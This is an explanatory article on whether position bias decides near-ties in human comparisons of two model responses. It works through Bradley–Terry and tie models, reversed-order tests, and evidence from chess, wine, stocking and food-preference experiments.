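# Does Position Bias Decide Near-Ties? Placement Effects in Human Comparisons of Two Model Responses

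## How response comparisons are collected, and what a near-tie is

Position bias is a tendency to choose a response because of its place (first or second, left or right) rather than its content. It matters to developers of language models, who collect human comparisons in bulk. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the choice goes into a dataset later used to train models or rank them publicly. Position may affect all of these choices slightly, or it may matter mainly when the person finds the two responses almost equally good. Which of these is true affects how much developers can learn from each choice.

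Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than the alternatives. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparing two answers often takes much less effort than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to write. Developers can often do without human judges when a program can check the result, as in mathematics or competitive programming. But no program can verify that a story is engaging, an example from Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of over 40,000 human comparisons.

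### From the prompt to the training run

On compar:IA, a French government website that Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe in *compar:IA* (2026), members of the public enter any prompt they like. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The user can continue the conversation before voting, and learns which models wrote the answers only after the vote. The site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Developers building a training dataset more often take prompts from logs of earlier chats and pay annotators to judge new responses to them.

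The two responses may come from two different models, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, or from one model under two conditions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, the same model answered each query once with access to notes about the user and once without. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that its public ranking site concentrated votes on models of similar performance, because the order of those models was the most uncertain. This policy suggests that close calls are common in data from such sites, although similar models can still give very different answers to a given prompt.

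Next, the software shows the responses on the screen, usually side by side. Copilot Arena, a coding tool that Chi, Chen and colleagues present in *Copilot Arena* (2025), instead stacks two code suggestions vertically, and the programmer accepts the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab. "Position" in that tool therefore combines at least reading order and the convenience of the key.

Some interfaces, such as Chatbot Arena's, let annotators answer "tie" or "both are bad" instead of picking a response. Others use a forced choice, in which annotators cannot declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) chose this format in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look harder at small differences. Their annotators also graded each preference as slight, plain or strong, and could reject both responses as invalid.

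Each comparison is recorded as a number. In the simplest case, it is 0 or 1, depending on which response won. HelpSteer2-Preference uses a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), with no zero option. Three to five people judge each pair, and the developers keep the three answers that agree most, average them and round the result to a whole number.

Training examples usually contain even less information about the comparison. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Liu and colleagues represent the training example as a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred response, without recording either response's position.

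### The Bradley–Terry model

These examples serve to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Developers usually build one from a language model by swapping its final layer for a layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

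P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The log-odds of preferring A equal A's score minus the other response's score. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.2 gives 55%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which amounts to a logistic regression on score differences. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

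The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the two responses' scores, so it ignores the side of the screen, the annotator's identity and the time of day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists among the model's assumptions that preferences depend only on score differences and that there are no annotator effects, and adds that the listed assumptions are often violated in practice. Position bias is one such violation. If annotators pick A 65% of the time when it is on the left and 55% of the time when it is on the right, no pair of scores can reproduce both figures, because swapping the sides does not change r(A) − r(B).

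The utility gap, written d, is how much better an annotator finds one response than the other. It is the annotator's internal counterpart to the score difference, and nobody observes it directly. When d is zero, the annotator is indifferent. A near-tie is a pair for which d is close to zero. There is no natural cut-off for "close", so any study that sorts pairs into near-ties and clear cases has to choose one, usually by using a stand-in for d such as a rating, a declared tie or disagreement among several people. These stand-ins do not always identify the same pairs.

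### Equal quality, similar wording and indifference

Two responses can be equally good by any reasonable standard while a particular reader strongly prefers one of them. This happens easily with open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of such requests, collected many human judgments on each item because several responses may be equally valid. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to relabel a sample of Chatbot Arena contests as experts. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 20% of the contests, which Chiang and colleagues attributed mostly to prompts without a correct answer, where one could argue for either response. When two experts firmly prefer opposite responses, their votes split evenly even though neither expert faced a near-tie.

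Averaged labels have the same problem. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the samples had an overall preference of 0, although no annotator could enter a zero. A zero arises when annotators disagree, for instance when two answer −1 and one answers 1. All three chose "slightly better", so each may have been close to indifferent, but the zero comes from their disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that a single score fitted to many people's choices depends on how the developer sampled and combined those choices, and is not a neutral "human preference". A score difference of zero in the fitted reward model is therefore weak evidence that any one annotator was undecided.

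Equal ratings don't reliably identify near-ties either. The HelpSteer2 annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Among pairs with the same helpfulness score, Wang and colleagues still found a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of cases. The scale is coarse, so two responses that both score 3 may differ noticeably in helpfulness.

Whether two responses are a near-tie is also a separate question from how similar their wording is. Two medical answers can be identical except that one gives a dose of 5 mg and the other 50 mg, and an annotator who knows the drug will easily choose between them. A reader can also have no preference between two texts that share almost no sentences. For its web-design dataset, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) removed declared ties and also required the two outputs to differ in at least 5% of their characters.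 The memory study used a program to screen 100 candidate pairs per participant and keep the 15 with the most substantial differences in content. Participants still answered "about the same" in 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, or 18%.

### Randomised order and the reversed-order repeat

The placement effect measures the size of position bias. It is the probability that annotators choose a response when it is shown first (on the left), minus the probability that they choose it when it is shown second (on the right). Suppose a prompt asks for a two-line birthday message to a colleague, and response A is warm while response B makes a joke. Suppose also that 60% of annotators would choose A if position had no effect, and that being on the left adds 5 percentage points to a response's share. A then wins 65% of the time on the left and 55% on the right, so the placement effect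 is 10 points.

If A always stood on the left, an analyst would see 65% and overrate it. Order randomisation, in which software assigns the sides by chance for each showing, is the standard protection. Show the pair to 1,000 people, 500 in each order, and A collects 325 votes from the left and 275 from the right. The total is 600, the same 60% as without any pull. Chi and colleagues randomise the order of their code suggestions for this reason, and so does *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which asked annotators to compare machine-written answers with real posts from a discussion platform. (The cancellation is exact here because the invented pull adds the same number of points on both sides. With other kinds of pull it can be approximate.)

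Without random placement, it is hard to interpret why annotators chose one position more often. Annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference chose Response 2 somewhat more often than Response 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response seen later may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. Random placement removes the second explanation, apart from chance imbalances. It also helps to record the order, as Chi and colleagues do by logging which model was on top, because nobody can estimate a placement effect from a dataset that lists only winners and losers.

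Randomising which response appears on the left protects averages from position bias, but not individual labels. Most pairs in a training set receive one judgment or a handful. If one annotator saw the birthday messages once, with A on the left, there is no judgment with the order reversed to offset the bias. Across the whole dataset, randomisation makes position unrelated to content, so position bias adds noise to the labels without systematically favouring, say, longer responses or those of one company.

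Randomisation also does not by itself guarantee an even split between the sides. In the birthday example, the left side wins 325 of the first 500 votes and 225 of the second 500, or 55% overall, however fairly the software shuffles. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that humans preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in a dataset with random positions. If researchers shuffled the responses before the humans voted, that figure is evidence of a very small average placement effect. If they shuffled them afterwards, when preparing the pairs for automated judges, the figure would have been about 50% whatever the humans' habits were.

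A more direct test is the reversed-order repeat, which shows the same pair again with the two responses swapped. An annotator who follows position rather than content picks the same side both times, and therefore a different response. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used this test on human annotators. For each instruction, the researchers drew 15 pairs of model outputs, made another 15 by reversing the order, and computed the share of pairs on which each annotator's choices showed the bias.

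Staying on the same side does not prove position bias, because people are inconsistent for other reasons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a consistency check in which ten participants returned after three days to judge stored pairs again, and they preferred the same response in only 51 of 75 comparisons. An annotator who tosses a fair coin would stay on the same side in half of all reversed-order repeats, with no position bias. The placement effect is therefore the share of repeats in which the annotator chose left both times minus the share in which the annotator chose right both times, which is zero for the coin-tosser.

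### What a 55% win rate leaves open

Suppose that annotators are nearly indifferent between the two birthday messages, and that across many such near-ties, with sides assigned at random, they choose the left response 55% of the time. In clear cases they choose it 50% of the time, because they pick the better response, which appears on the left in half of the comparisons.

The figures imply a placement effect of about 10 points on near-ties, so at least ten choices in a hundred depended on the side. The other ninety or so may reflect faint preferences or guesses, and guesses would carry no information about the responses even without position bias. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts a 55% rate of left choices for a genuine score difference of 0.2, so if the same kind of response had always been on the left, a reward model could have learned the placement effect as a difference in quality.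 The same 55% would result if a tenth of annotators always chose left when stuck while the rest chose at random with equal probability, or if every annotator leaned slightly to the left. The placement effect would change differently in these two cases as the utility gap grows, but the 55% alone is not enough to tell them apart.

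## Three models of how position enters a choice

A left share of 55% on near-ties does not show how the placement effect changes as the quality gap between the responses grows. Three simple models predict different changes. In each model, if response A is better than response B by d, the placement effect at that gap is the chance that the annotator picks A when A comes first minus the chance when A comes second.

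### A constant shift in appeal

The constant-shift model adds the same amount, b, to the log-odds of choosing whichever response comes first. Write σ(x) for the Bradley–Terry curve, 1 / (1 + e^−x). Then:

P(A chosen when first) = σ(d + b)

P(A chosen when second) = σ(d − b)

Placement effect = σ(d + b) − σ(d − b)

Davidson and Beaver added this order term to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, and statisticians use it to model home advantage in sport and the advantage of playing white in chess. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, a study of chess results, Glickman (2025) writes the term as α/2, which counts for the player with white and against the player with black. The b used here equals α/2.

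With b = 0.2, first place multiplies a response's odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22, on every pair. Between two equally good responses, A wins 55.0% of the time from first place and 45.0% from second. At a gap of 3, it wins 96.1% and 94.3% of the time, respectively. The placement effect drops from 10 points to 1.8 because the curve is steep around 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. For small b, the effect is roughly 2b × p(1 − p), where p is A's win rate without position bias. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%.

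Some statisticians replace σ with a normal curve. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, add the order effect as a constant inside that curve. In their simulated tournaments they set it to 0.2, which gives the first of two equal items about 58% of the wins. The same number would have a smaller effect in the logistic version, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 instead of 1. Apart from this difference in scale, the choice of curve hardly matters. Bradley (1982), reviewing the field in *Paired Comparisons* three decades after the original paper, wrote that the two versions "give very similar results in applications."

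### A guess when the annotator is undecided

In the undecided-guess model, position matters only when the annotator cannot tell which response is better. The most similar published model is the indecision model from perception research, which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) set out in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* for experiments in which people compare two stimuli, such as two patterns or two lines. They start by noting that in the usual model of a forced choice, people decide on any perceived difference, however tiny, while in the usual model of a "same or different?" question, people answer "same" whenever the difference is small. Both models can't be right about the same observers, and researchers who run forced-choice experiments often tell participants to guess when they see no difference.

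In the indecision model, a person perceives the true difference between the two options plus random noise. They judge the first option better if the perceived difference falls beyond one boundary, judge the second better if it falls beyond the other, and are undecided if it falls in between. If the format forces a choice, an undecided person guesses, and may guess one side more often than the other.

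A simple version for response pairs has normal noise with a variance of 1, an undecided zone running from −δ to δ, and a probability γ of guessing the first response. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The probability of being undecided, U(d), is then:

U(d) = Φ(δ − d) − Φ(−δ − d)

P(A chosen when first) = Φ(d − δ) + γ × U(d)

P(A chosen when second) = Φ(d − δ) + (1 − γ) × U(d)

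Placement effect = (2γ − 1) × U(d)

The term Φ(d − δ) is the chance that A seems clearly better. It doesn't depend on the order, so it drops out of the difference. García-Pérez (2014) works through the corresponding equations for judgments of duration in *Does time ever fly or slow down?* He notes that with a symmetric zone, the two orders give identical results only when people guess each side equally often.

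With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, an annotator comparing two equally good responses is undecided 38.3% of the time, so the placement effect is 0.2 × 38.3, or 7.7 points. In the other 61.7% of cases, noise makes one response look better, and the annotator picks it without guessing. Noise can also make unequal responses look about equally good, so the annotator is still undecided 24.2% of the time at a gap of 1, though only 0.6% of the time at a gap of 3.

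A wider zone with a weaker guessing habit can produce effects similar to those of a narrower zone with a stronger habit. Doubling the zone's width (δ = 1) and weakening the habit (γ = 0.556) gives the same 7.7 points at a gap of zero, and 5.4 points instead of 4.8 at a gap of 1. γ is also an average, so individual annotators may lean to different degrees.

### Careless clicks

In the careless-click model, the annotator ignores the content on a share c of pairs and clicks the first response with probability g. On all other pairs the annotator chooses by content alone, so A wins with probability σ(d) from either side:

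P(A chosen when first) = (1 − c) × σ(d) + c × g

P(A chosen when second) = (1 − c) × σ(d) + c × (1 − g)

Placement effect = c × (2g − 1)

The last line does not contain the gap. If an annotator clicks left without reading on a tenth of the pairs, the placement effect is 10 points on both near-ties and the most lopsided comparisons. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana model something similar by giving observers a small probability of misreporting a judgment, for instance by pressing the wrong key. Such errors produce a placement effect only if people misreport one side more often than the other.

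The table gives the placement effect in percentage points, with b = 0.2 for the constant shift, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.6 for the undecided guess, and c = 10% for careless clicks, all of which go to the first response. Because of the difference in units mentioned above, a gap of 1 is a larger advantage in the undecided-guess column than in the other two.

| Utility gap d | Constant shift | Undecided guess | Careless click |
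|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

### Why concentration on near-ties does not prove tie-breaking

A placement effect can be larger among close pairs even if annotators never use position to break ties. Suppose an analyst sorts human comparisons by how close the responses are and finds a placement effect of 10 points among the closest pairs and 2 points among the clearest. The constant-shift column shows the same pattern, although annotators in that model lean towards the first response equally on close and clear pairs. The effect is smaller on clear pairs because the lean rarely changes the outcome when one response is much better.

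One might hope to avoid the problem by measuring position bias in log-odds instead of percentage points. Under the constant-shift model, the log-odds of choosing A differ between the two orders by 2b, which is 0.40 at every gap. An undecided guess ought to look different, since position plays no part once the annotator has made up their mind. In the example above, however, the difference in log-odds is 0.31, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.38 at gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3. It even rises a little. The annotator is undecided less and less often as the gap grows, but also picks the worse response less and less often, and the two probabilities shrink at nearly the same rate. So a habit that operates only on ties can pass for a constant shift in a standard statistical analysis. (The careless clicks do stand out on this scale, where the difference climbs from 0.40 to 1.32.)

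The two models' predictions are even closer when compared on a shared scale. Since nobody observes d, an analyst might instead order pairs by how often the better response wins, averaged over the two orders. With b set to 0.153, the constant-shift model matches the undecided-guess model's placement effect of 7.7 points at a gap of zero. Where the better response wins 81% of the time, the undecided-guess model gives an effect of 4.8 points and the constant-shift model 4.7. Where it wins 96% of the time, they give 1.2 and 1.1. The difference at 81% is just under 0.2 points before rounding, and would take about 800,000 votes on pairs at that one gap to reach two standard errors, so no realistic set of forced choices could distinguish the models by the shape of this curve.

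García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found the same problem in simulations. They simulated 2,000 sets of observers with known boundaries, gave each 40 trials per order at 11 levels of difference, and tried to recover the boundaries from the answers. The estimates were close to the true values when observers could answer "undecided", but very poor when they were forced to choose. Many combinations of zone width and guessing habit, including some with no undecided zone, fitted the same forced choices equally well. The same thing happened when they refitted published forced-choice data from the laboratory.

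Forced choices can still test the careless-click model, at least as a complete explanation. Someone who clicks left without reading will sometimes choose a terrible response, which limits how often a good response can win from the right. If good responses on the right win 97% of the clearest comparisons, careless left clicks account for at most 3% of the votes and produce a placement effect of at most 3 points. A sizeable effect that persists among clear cases is harder to interpret. Analysts sort pairs using imperfect stand-ins for d, such as other people's ratings, so some "clear" pairs will have been near-ties for the annotator who judged them. These pairs alone would produce some placement effect in the group even if position mattered only for guesses.

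For developers, the choice between the constant-shift and undecided-guess models matters mostly because they call for different remedies. Letting annotators say they can't decide would remove biased guesses from the data, but not a shift that also affects annotators who have a preference.

### Letting annotators say they are undecided

A tie option also makes the models easier to tell apart. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model allow ties but make different assumptions about where ties come from. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds both into a method for training language models on comparisons and briefly explains the reasoning behind each.

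Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They argued that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough for a small difference will declare a tie, so a response has to be ahead by some threshold t before it wins:

P(A wins) = σ(d − t)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − t)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

This model has the same undecided zone, but the noise is logistic instead of normal, and undecided raters press a tie button instead of guessing. Chen and colleagues set the threshold t so that two equally good responses tie half the time, which makes t equal to ln 3, or about 1.1.

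Davidson, in 1970, started from a rule about choice instead. He wanted the odds of A winning against B winning to depend only on their strengths, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, whether or not ties are possible. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. In Davidson's model the three outcomes have probabilities in these proportions:

A wins : B wins : tie = e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that ties are most likely between equals, where their probability is ν / (2 + ν), and that the other votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Glickman credits David (1988) with adding the order term. In the proportions above, d becomes d + b when A comes first and d − b when A comes second.

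If we discard the ties, we can compare the decisive votes in each order. The Davidson model with an order term gives A a share of σ(d + b) from first place and σ(d − b) from second. These are the constant-shift formulas, so the placement effect among decisive votes matches the values in the table, such as 10.0 points at a gap of zero and 7.9 at a gap of 1. Under the undecided-guess model with a symmetric zone, annotators who would have guessed choose the tie instead, so A wins with probability Φ(d − δ) from either position and the placement effect among decisive votes is zero at every gap. Distinguishing 10 points from zero is far easier than distinguishing 4.8 from 4.7. About 400 decisive votes on near-ties are enough for a 10-point effect to reach two standard errors.

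The test assumes that the tie zone is symmetric. Suppose an annotator picks the left response when it seems at least 0.3 better than the right one, but picks the right response only when it seems at least 0.7 better, and otherwise declares a tie. The tie zone is as wide as before (δ = 0.5) but has shifted by 0.2. If the two responses are equally good and the noise is normal with variance 1, the annotator chooses left 38% of the time, chooses right 24% of the time and declares a tie 38% of the time. Although the annotator never guesses, the left response wins 61% of the decisive votes.

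Varin and Firth's equations show that this is the constant-shift model under another description. They combine an order effect with a symmetric tie threshold, which in the notation used here puts the boundaries at −δ − b and δ − b, or −0.7 and 0.3 when b is 0.2. The left response may appeal to the annotator slightly more, or the annotator may demand less evidence before choosing it. Both explanations give the same probabilities for the three answers, so we can't tell from the votes which is right. García-Pérez makes the same point with curves for the two orders, which coincide when the tie zone is symmetric and separate when it is asymmetric.

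A placement effect among decisive votes therefore rules out the simplest tie-breaking account, but not every account based on indecision. Finding no effect is more informative, since it counts against both a constant shift and a lopsided zone. Even then, the analyst should look at annotators individually if there are enough votes, because their leanings could cancel in pooled data. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana refitted data from observers whose zones leaned in different directions and by different amounts.

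The tie button adds two other complications. Some undecided annotators may pick a side anyway, especially if the instructions discourage ties. Their guesses count as decisive votes and create a placement effect on near-ties that disappears on clear pairs, just as in forced choices. Careless clicks also make up a larger share of the decisive votes on close pairs, because careful annotators choose the tie there while careless ones still pick a side. With the figures used so far (careless clicks on a tenth of the pairs, all of them on the left, and otherwise an undecided zone with δ = 0.5), the effect among decisive votes is about 15 points on exact ties and 10 points on clear pairs. A shift combined with a threshold also increases the effect among decisive votes. If b is 0.2 and ties follow the Rao–Kupper model with t = 1.1, the effect between equally good responses is 14.9 points, about 1.5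 times as large as in a forced choice. An analyst who compares only the decisive votes before and after a developer adds a tie option could therefore conclude that the option had made annotators more biased.

The same two families also apply when annotators grade how strongly they prefer a response. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) describes two standard models for graded comparisons, one that cuts a continuous scale at several thresholds and one that compares neighbouring grades. When the only grades are win, tie and loss, the first becomes the Rao–Kupper model and the second becomes Davidson's.

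### What changes when the order is reversed

Reversed-order repeats are another way to measure the placement effect, and they help separate it from plain inconsistency. Suppose the annotator compares A with B once in each order. A reversal occurs when the annotator picks the first response both times or the second both times.

Let p₁ be the probability of choosing A when A is first, and p₂ the probability when A is second. If the two judgments are independent:

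P(first both times) = p₁ × (1 − p₂)

P(second both times) = (1 − p₁) × p₂

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p₁ − p₂, which is the placement effect. The result holds even without independence, for example when annotators remember their earlier answer and repeat it. Choosing A both times adds one to the count behind p₁ and one to the count behind p₂, so it cancels out of the difference, and choosing B both times adds to neither. (Memory can still change p₁ and p₂ themselves, which then no longer describe a fresh judgment.)

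Random noise adds the same amount to both kinds of reversal. Write p for the average of p₁ and p₂, and e for the placement effect. Then:

P(first both times) = p(1 − p) + e/2 + e²/4

P(second both times) = p(1 − p) − e/2 + e²/4

An annotator with no position bias would produce the term p(1 − p). In the constant-shift model with b = 0.2 and two equally good responses, the annotator picks the response shown first both times on 30.25% of repeats and the one shown second both times on 20.25%. The choice changes with the order on just over half of repeats, while the placement effect is 10 percentage points. Reporting that total as position bias would overstate the net placement effect about fivefold.

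The total is also misleading about near-ties, because p(1 − p) is largest when the responses are equal. In the same example, the choice changes on 50.5% of repeats at a gap of zero and on 9.2% at a gap of 3. Without any position bias, the figures would be 50% and 9.0%. Ordinary inconsistency would therefore produce reversals mostly on close pairs, so finding that pattern gives no evidence about position until someone splits the reversals into those that favoured the first response and those that favoured the second.

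The difference between the two counts can also miss position bias when annotators favor opposite sides. If half always click left and the other half always click right, every reversed repeat changes the answer, the two counts are equal, and the placement effect for the group is zero. Repeating some pairs in their original order would reveal this bias. For an annotator who judges independently each time, the rate of changed answers in reversed repeats exceeds the average rate in same-order repeats by e². Because e is squared, left-leaning and right-leaning annotators both increase this gap. The gap would be 100 points in the example above, but an ordinary placement effect of 10 points adds only 1 point, which few studies would have enough repeats to detect.

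### When quality matters as well as the gap

In all three models, the placement effect is either constant or depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it is the same for a near-tie between two excellent responses as for one between two terrible ones. Glickman questions this assumption for chess, where strong players draw more often and may be better at turning the first-move advantage into a win. He replaces the fixed order term with α₀ + α₁ × (average strength of the two players), and lets the propensity to draw vary with average strength in the same way. If both new slopes are zero, the model reduces to David's.

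He fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Chess Opens of 2006 to 2019. For evenly matched players of average strength, white won an estimated 54.5% of decisive games, which corresponds to b of about 0.18. For evenly matched strong players (two units above the average on the log-odds scale), the figure rose to 55.4%. The 95% interval for the slope behind this rise runs from 0.000 to 0.074, so the evidence that the order effect grows with strength is thin. An earlier look at 11,802 decisive games between tournament players was, in Glickman's own description, less conclusive about white's advantage than about draws. The evidence on draws is much firmer, with a slope of 0.120 and an interval from 0.103 to 0.138. Leaving colour aside, his formula and estimates put the chance of a draw at about 24% between two average players and 28% between two strong ones. (The paper prints 48.9% for the strong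 players, which appears to be an arithmetical slip.)

Playing white is a real advantage in chess, but appearing on the left doesn't make a response better, so we can infer little about annotators from the size of the chess effect. The structure of the model could still apply to them. Annotators might search harder for a reason to choose between two good answers than between two bad ones, or give up sooner when both are long and competent. If so, the placement effect would differ between near-ties at the top and bottom of the quality range. The effect could also look concentrated on near-ties for an indirect reason, for example if it is strongest among the best responses and those tend to be close in quality. An analyst can check this by comparing pairs with the same quality gap but different average quality.

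Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, model automated judges with a constant order term and a probability of indecision that varies with the gap between the texts. They ask a language model to name the features on which two texts differ, such as years of experience in two job applications, and to say which text is ahead on each. They treat an unmentioned feature as a sign that the texts are close on it. The probability that the judge doesn't mention a feature has the same form as Davidson's tie probability, except that it falls faster as the gap grows and does not depend on the order. If the judge does mention the feature, it puts the text shown first ahead with probability σ(d + b), where d is that text's lead on the feature and b is the order term.

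Position bias therefore still affects decisive verdicts in this model, and Arnaudo and colleagues report a preference for one position in their experiments. They use a single b for all features, and say that refitting the model with a separate b for each feature left the scores almost unchanged when the order was random. But b does not vary with the gap in either version, so a good fit would not show that the judge's position bias is equally strong in close and clear comparisons.

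## Experiments with identical and hard-to-distinguish options

Studies of model responses have to use a proxy for the utility gap, but psychologists and food scientists can sometimes set the gap themselves. If they pour the same wine into two glasses and ask which is better, the true gap is zero, so a consistent preference for the first glass can't come from a difference between the wines. Perception researchers can also widen the gap in small steps, such as by tilting a pattern half a degree at a time, and measure how the bias changes.

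### Identical goods

The best-known experiment with identical options was partly an accident. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported that they had tried and failed to manipulate the smell of garments, but had found an effect of position. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one.

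In a choice between two responses, a ratio of four to one would mean a placement effect of 60 points (80% minus 20%). With four items it may mean nothing of the kind. Suppose each shopper works from left to right, compares every pair of stockings with the best so far, and tosses a fair coin because there is no difference to find. The left-most pair has to survive three tosses, which happens one time in eight. The right-most pair has to win only one, which happens half the time. The ratio is exactly four to one, although the shopper leans towards neither side in any single comparison. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people had a shopper's habit of holding off on the garments they saw early, but the coin-tosser needs no such habit. (The ratio is also imprecise. With 52 people, the left-most pair can't have collected more than about 11 choices.)

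In a companion study, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns, and again picked the right-most far too often. Nisbett and Wilson call the effect "quite large" only for the stockings, so position may have had less influence when the garments differed. But they give no ratio for the nightgowns, and the two studies differed in more than how similar the garments were.

When asked for their reasons, none of the participants mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common conclusion that such answers prove introspection untrustworthy. Either way, asking annotators whether the side of the screen swayed them is unlikely to reveal much.

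An experiment with wine is closer to the comparison of two responses. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste several local wines made from one grape. In fact, each person received the same wine in every glass. They tasted two, three, four or five glasses in sequence, with about 25 seconds for each glass and 10 seconds between glasses, and then named their favourite. Of the 32 people who tasted two glasses, about 70% chose the first (22 people, calculated from the chi-square statistic of 4.50).

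Because the two wines were the same, the placement effect is the first glass's share minus the second's, or about 38 points. That is far larger than the 10 points used as an example earlier, and in the constant-shift model it corresponds to a b of about 0.8 instead of 0.2. But with only 32 choices, the 95% interval for the first glass's share runs from about 51% to 82%, so the placement effect could be anywhere from 3 to 64 points.

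In the longer sequences, the first wine kept an advantage over the second and third, and among knowledgeable tasters the last of four or five wines also did well. Mantonakis and colleagues explain both findings with one process, in which tasters compare each new wine with their current favourite and keep the favourite about 70% of the time. The first of two wines therefore wins 70% of the time. The first of five must win four comparisons, which happens 24% of the time, while the last must win only one, which happens 30% of the time. They suggest that less knowledgeable tasters stopped making these comparisons as the sequence went on, so later wines gained no advantage.

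The direction of a position effect can therefore depend on how many options people compare, even if their habits stay the same. Evidence from pairs is the most relevant to response comparisons, and some of it agrees with the wine result. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) found that people more often chose the first of two consumer items shown in quick succession. Being first helped even an unappealing option (a criminal), so it did not merely exaggerate how good or bad an option seemed. By contrast, Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018) coded records from 136 real tastings of seven whiskies each and found that drinkers gave the last whisky their highest ratings and voted it their favourite more often. The whiskies differed, so these records isolate the effect of position less cleanly than tastings of identical wines do.

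In the wine experiment, the more knowledgeable tasters favoured the first glass more strongly than the less knowledgeable ones in sequences of two and three. Only 13 of the more knowledgeable tasters tasted two glasses, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support the assumption that expert annotators would be less affected by position than novices. Researchers have raised similar ideas about elections. Mantonakis and colleagues cite Miller and Krosnick's 1998 study of candidates' names as evidence for a first-place advantage, and attribute to it the explanation that people's attention flags and they settle for an acceptable option.

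### "No preference" answers in food science

Food companies use paired preference tests to find out, for example, whether consumers prefer a new recipe. The standard from ASTM, a body that publishes test methods, allows testers to either force a choice or offer a "no preference" option. Analysts have to treat the results differently when that option is offered.

Researchers check the second format with a placebo pair, which is two samples of the same product. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) used such pairs of potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies to measure the test's hidden demand characteristics. These are cues that lead people to think a certain kind of answer is expected. A person who has agreed to a preference test may feel that answering "no preference" is a failure to do the job.

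*Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, describes it as well established that a sizable proportion of people will state a preference between identical samples even when they could decline. It also reports that Ennis and Ennis (2012) proposed measuring this proportion separately for each product category, since it can differ between categories. Compusense's *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015) notes that relatively few consumers choose "no preference" for an identical pair.

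These preferences can arise without position bias. In the earlier example of an undecided zone (δ = 0.5), noise alone would lead 62% of people to state a preference between two identical samples. Two sips of the same juice can taste different, so a taster can honestly prefer one. Other tasters may notice no difference and pick a sample to be helpful. To find position bias, researchers have to split the answers by tasting order, since only these guesses are likely to favour one position.

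*Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* describes one such preference, called "tried first" bias. In the test, 208 consumers of fermented milk received three samples, one of them a reference, and said which of the others matched the reference and which they preferred. In the first round, they tended to prefer the sample they had matched to the reference. An early sample can therefore benefit from familiarity, and so can a later sample that seems similar to it.

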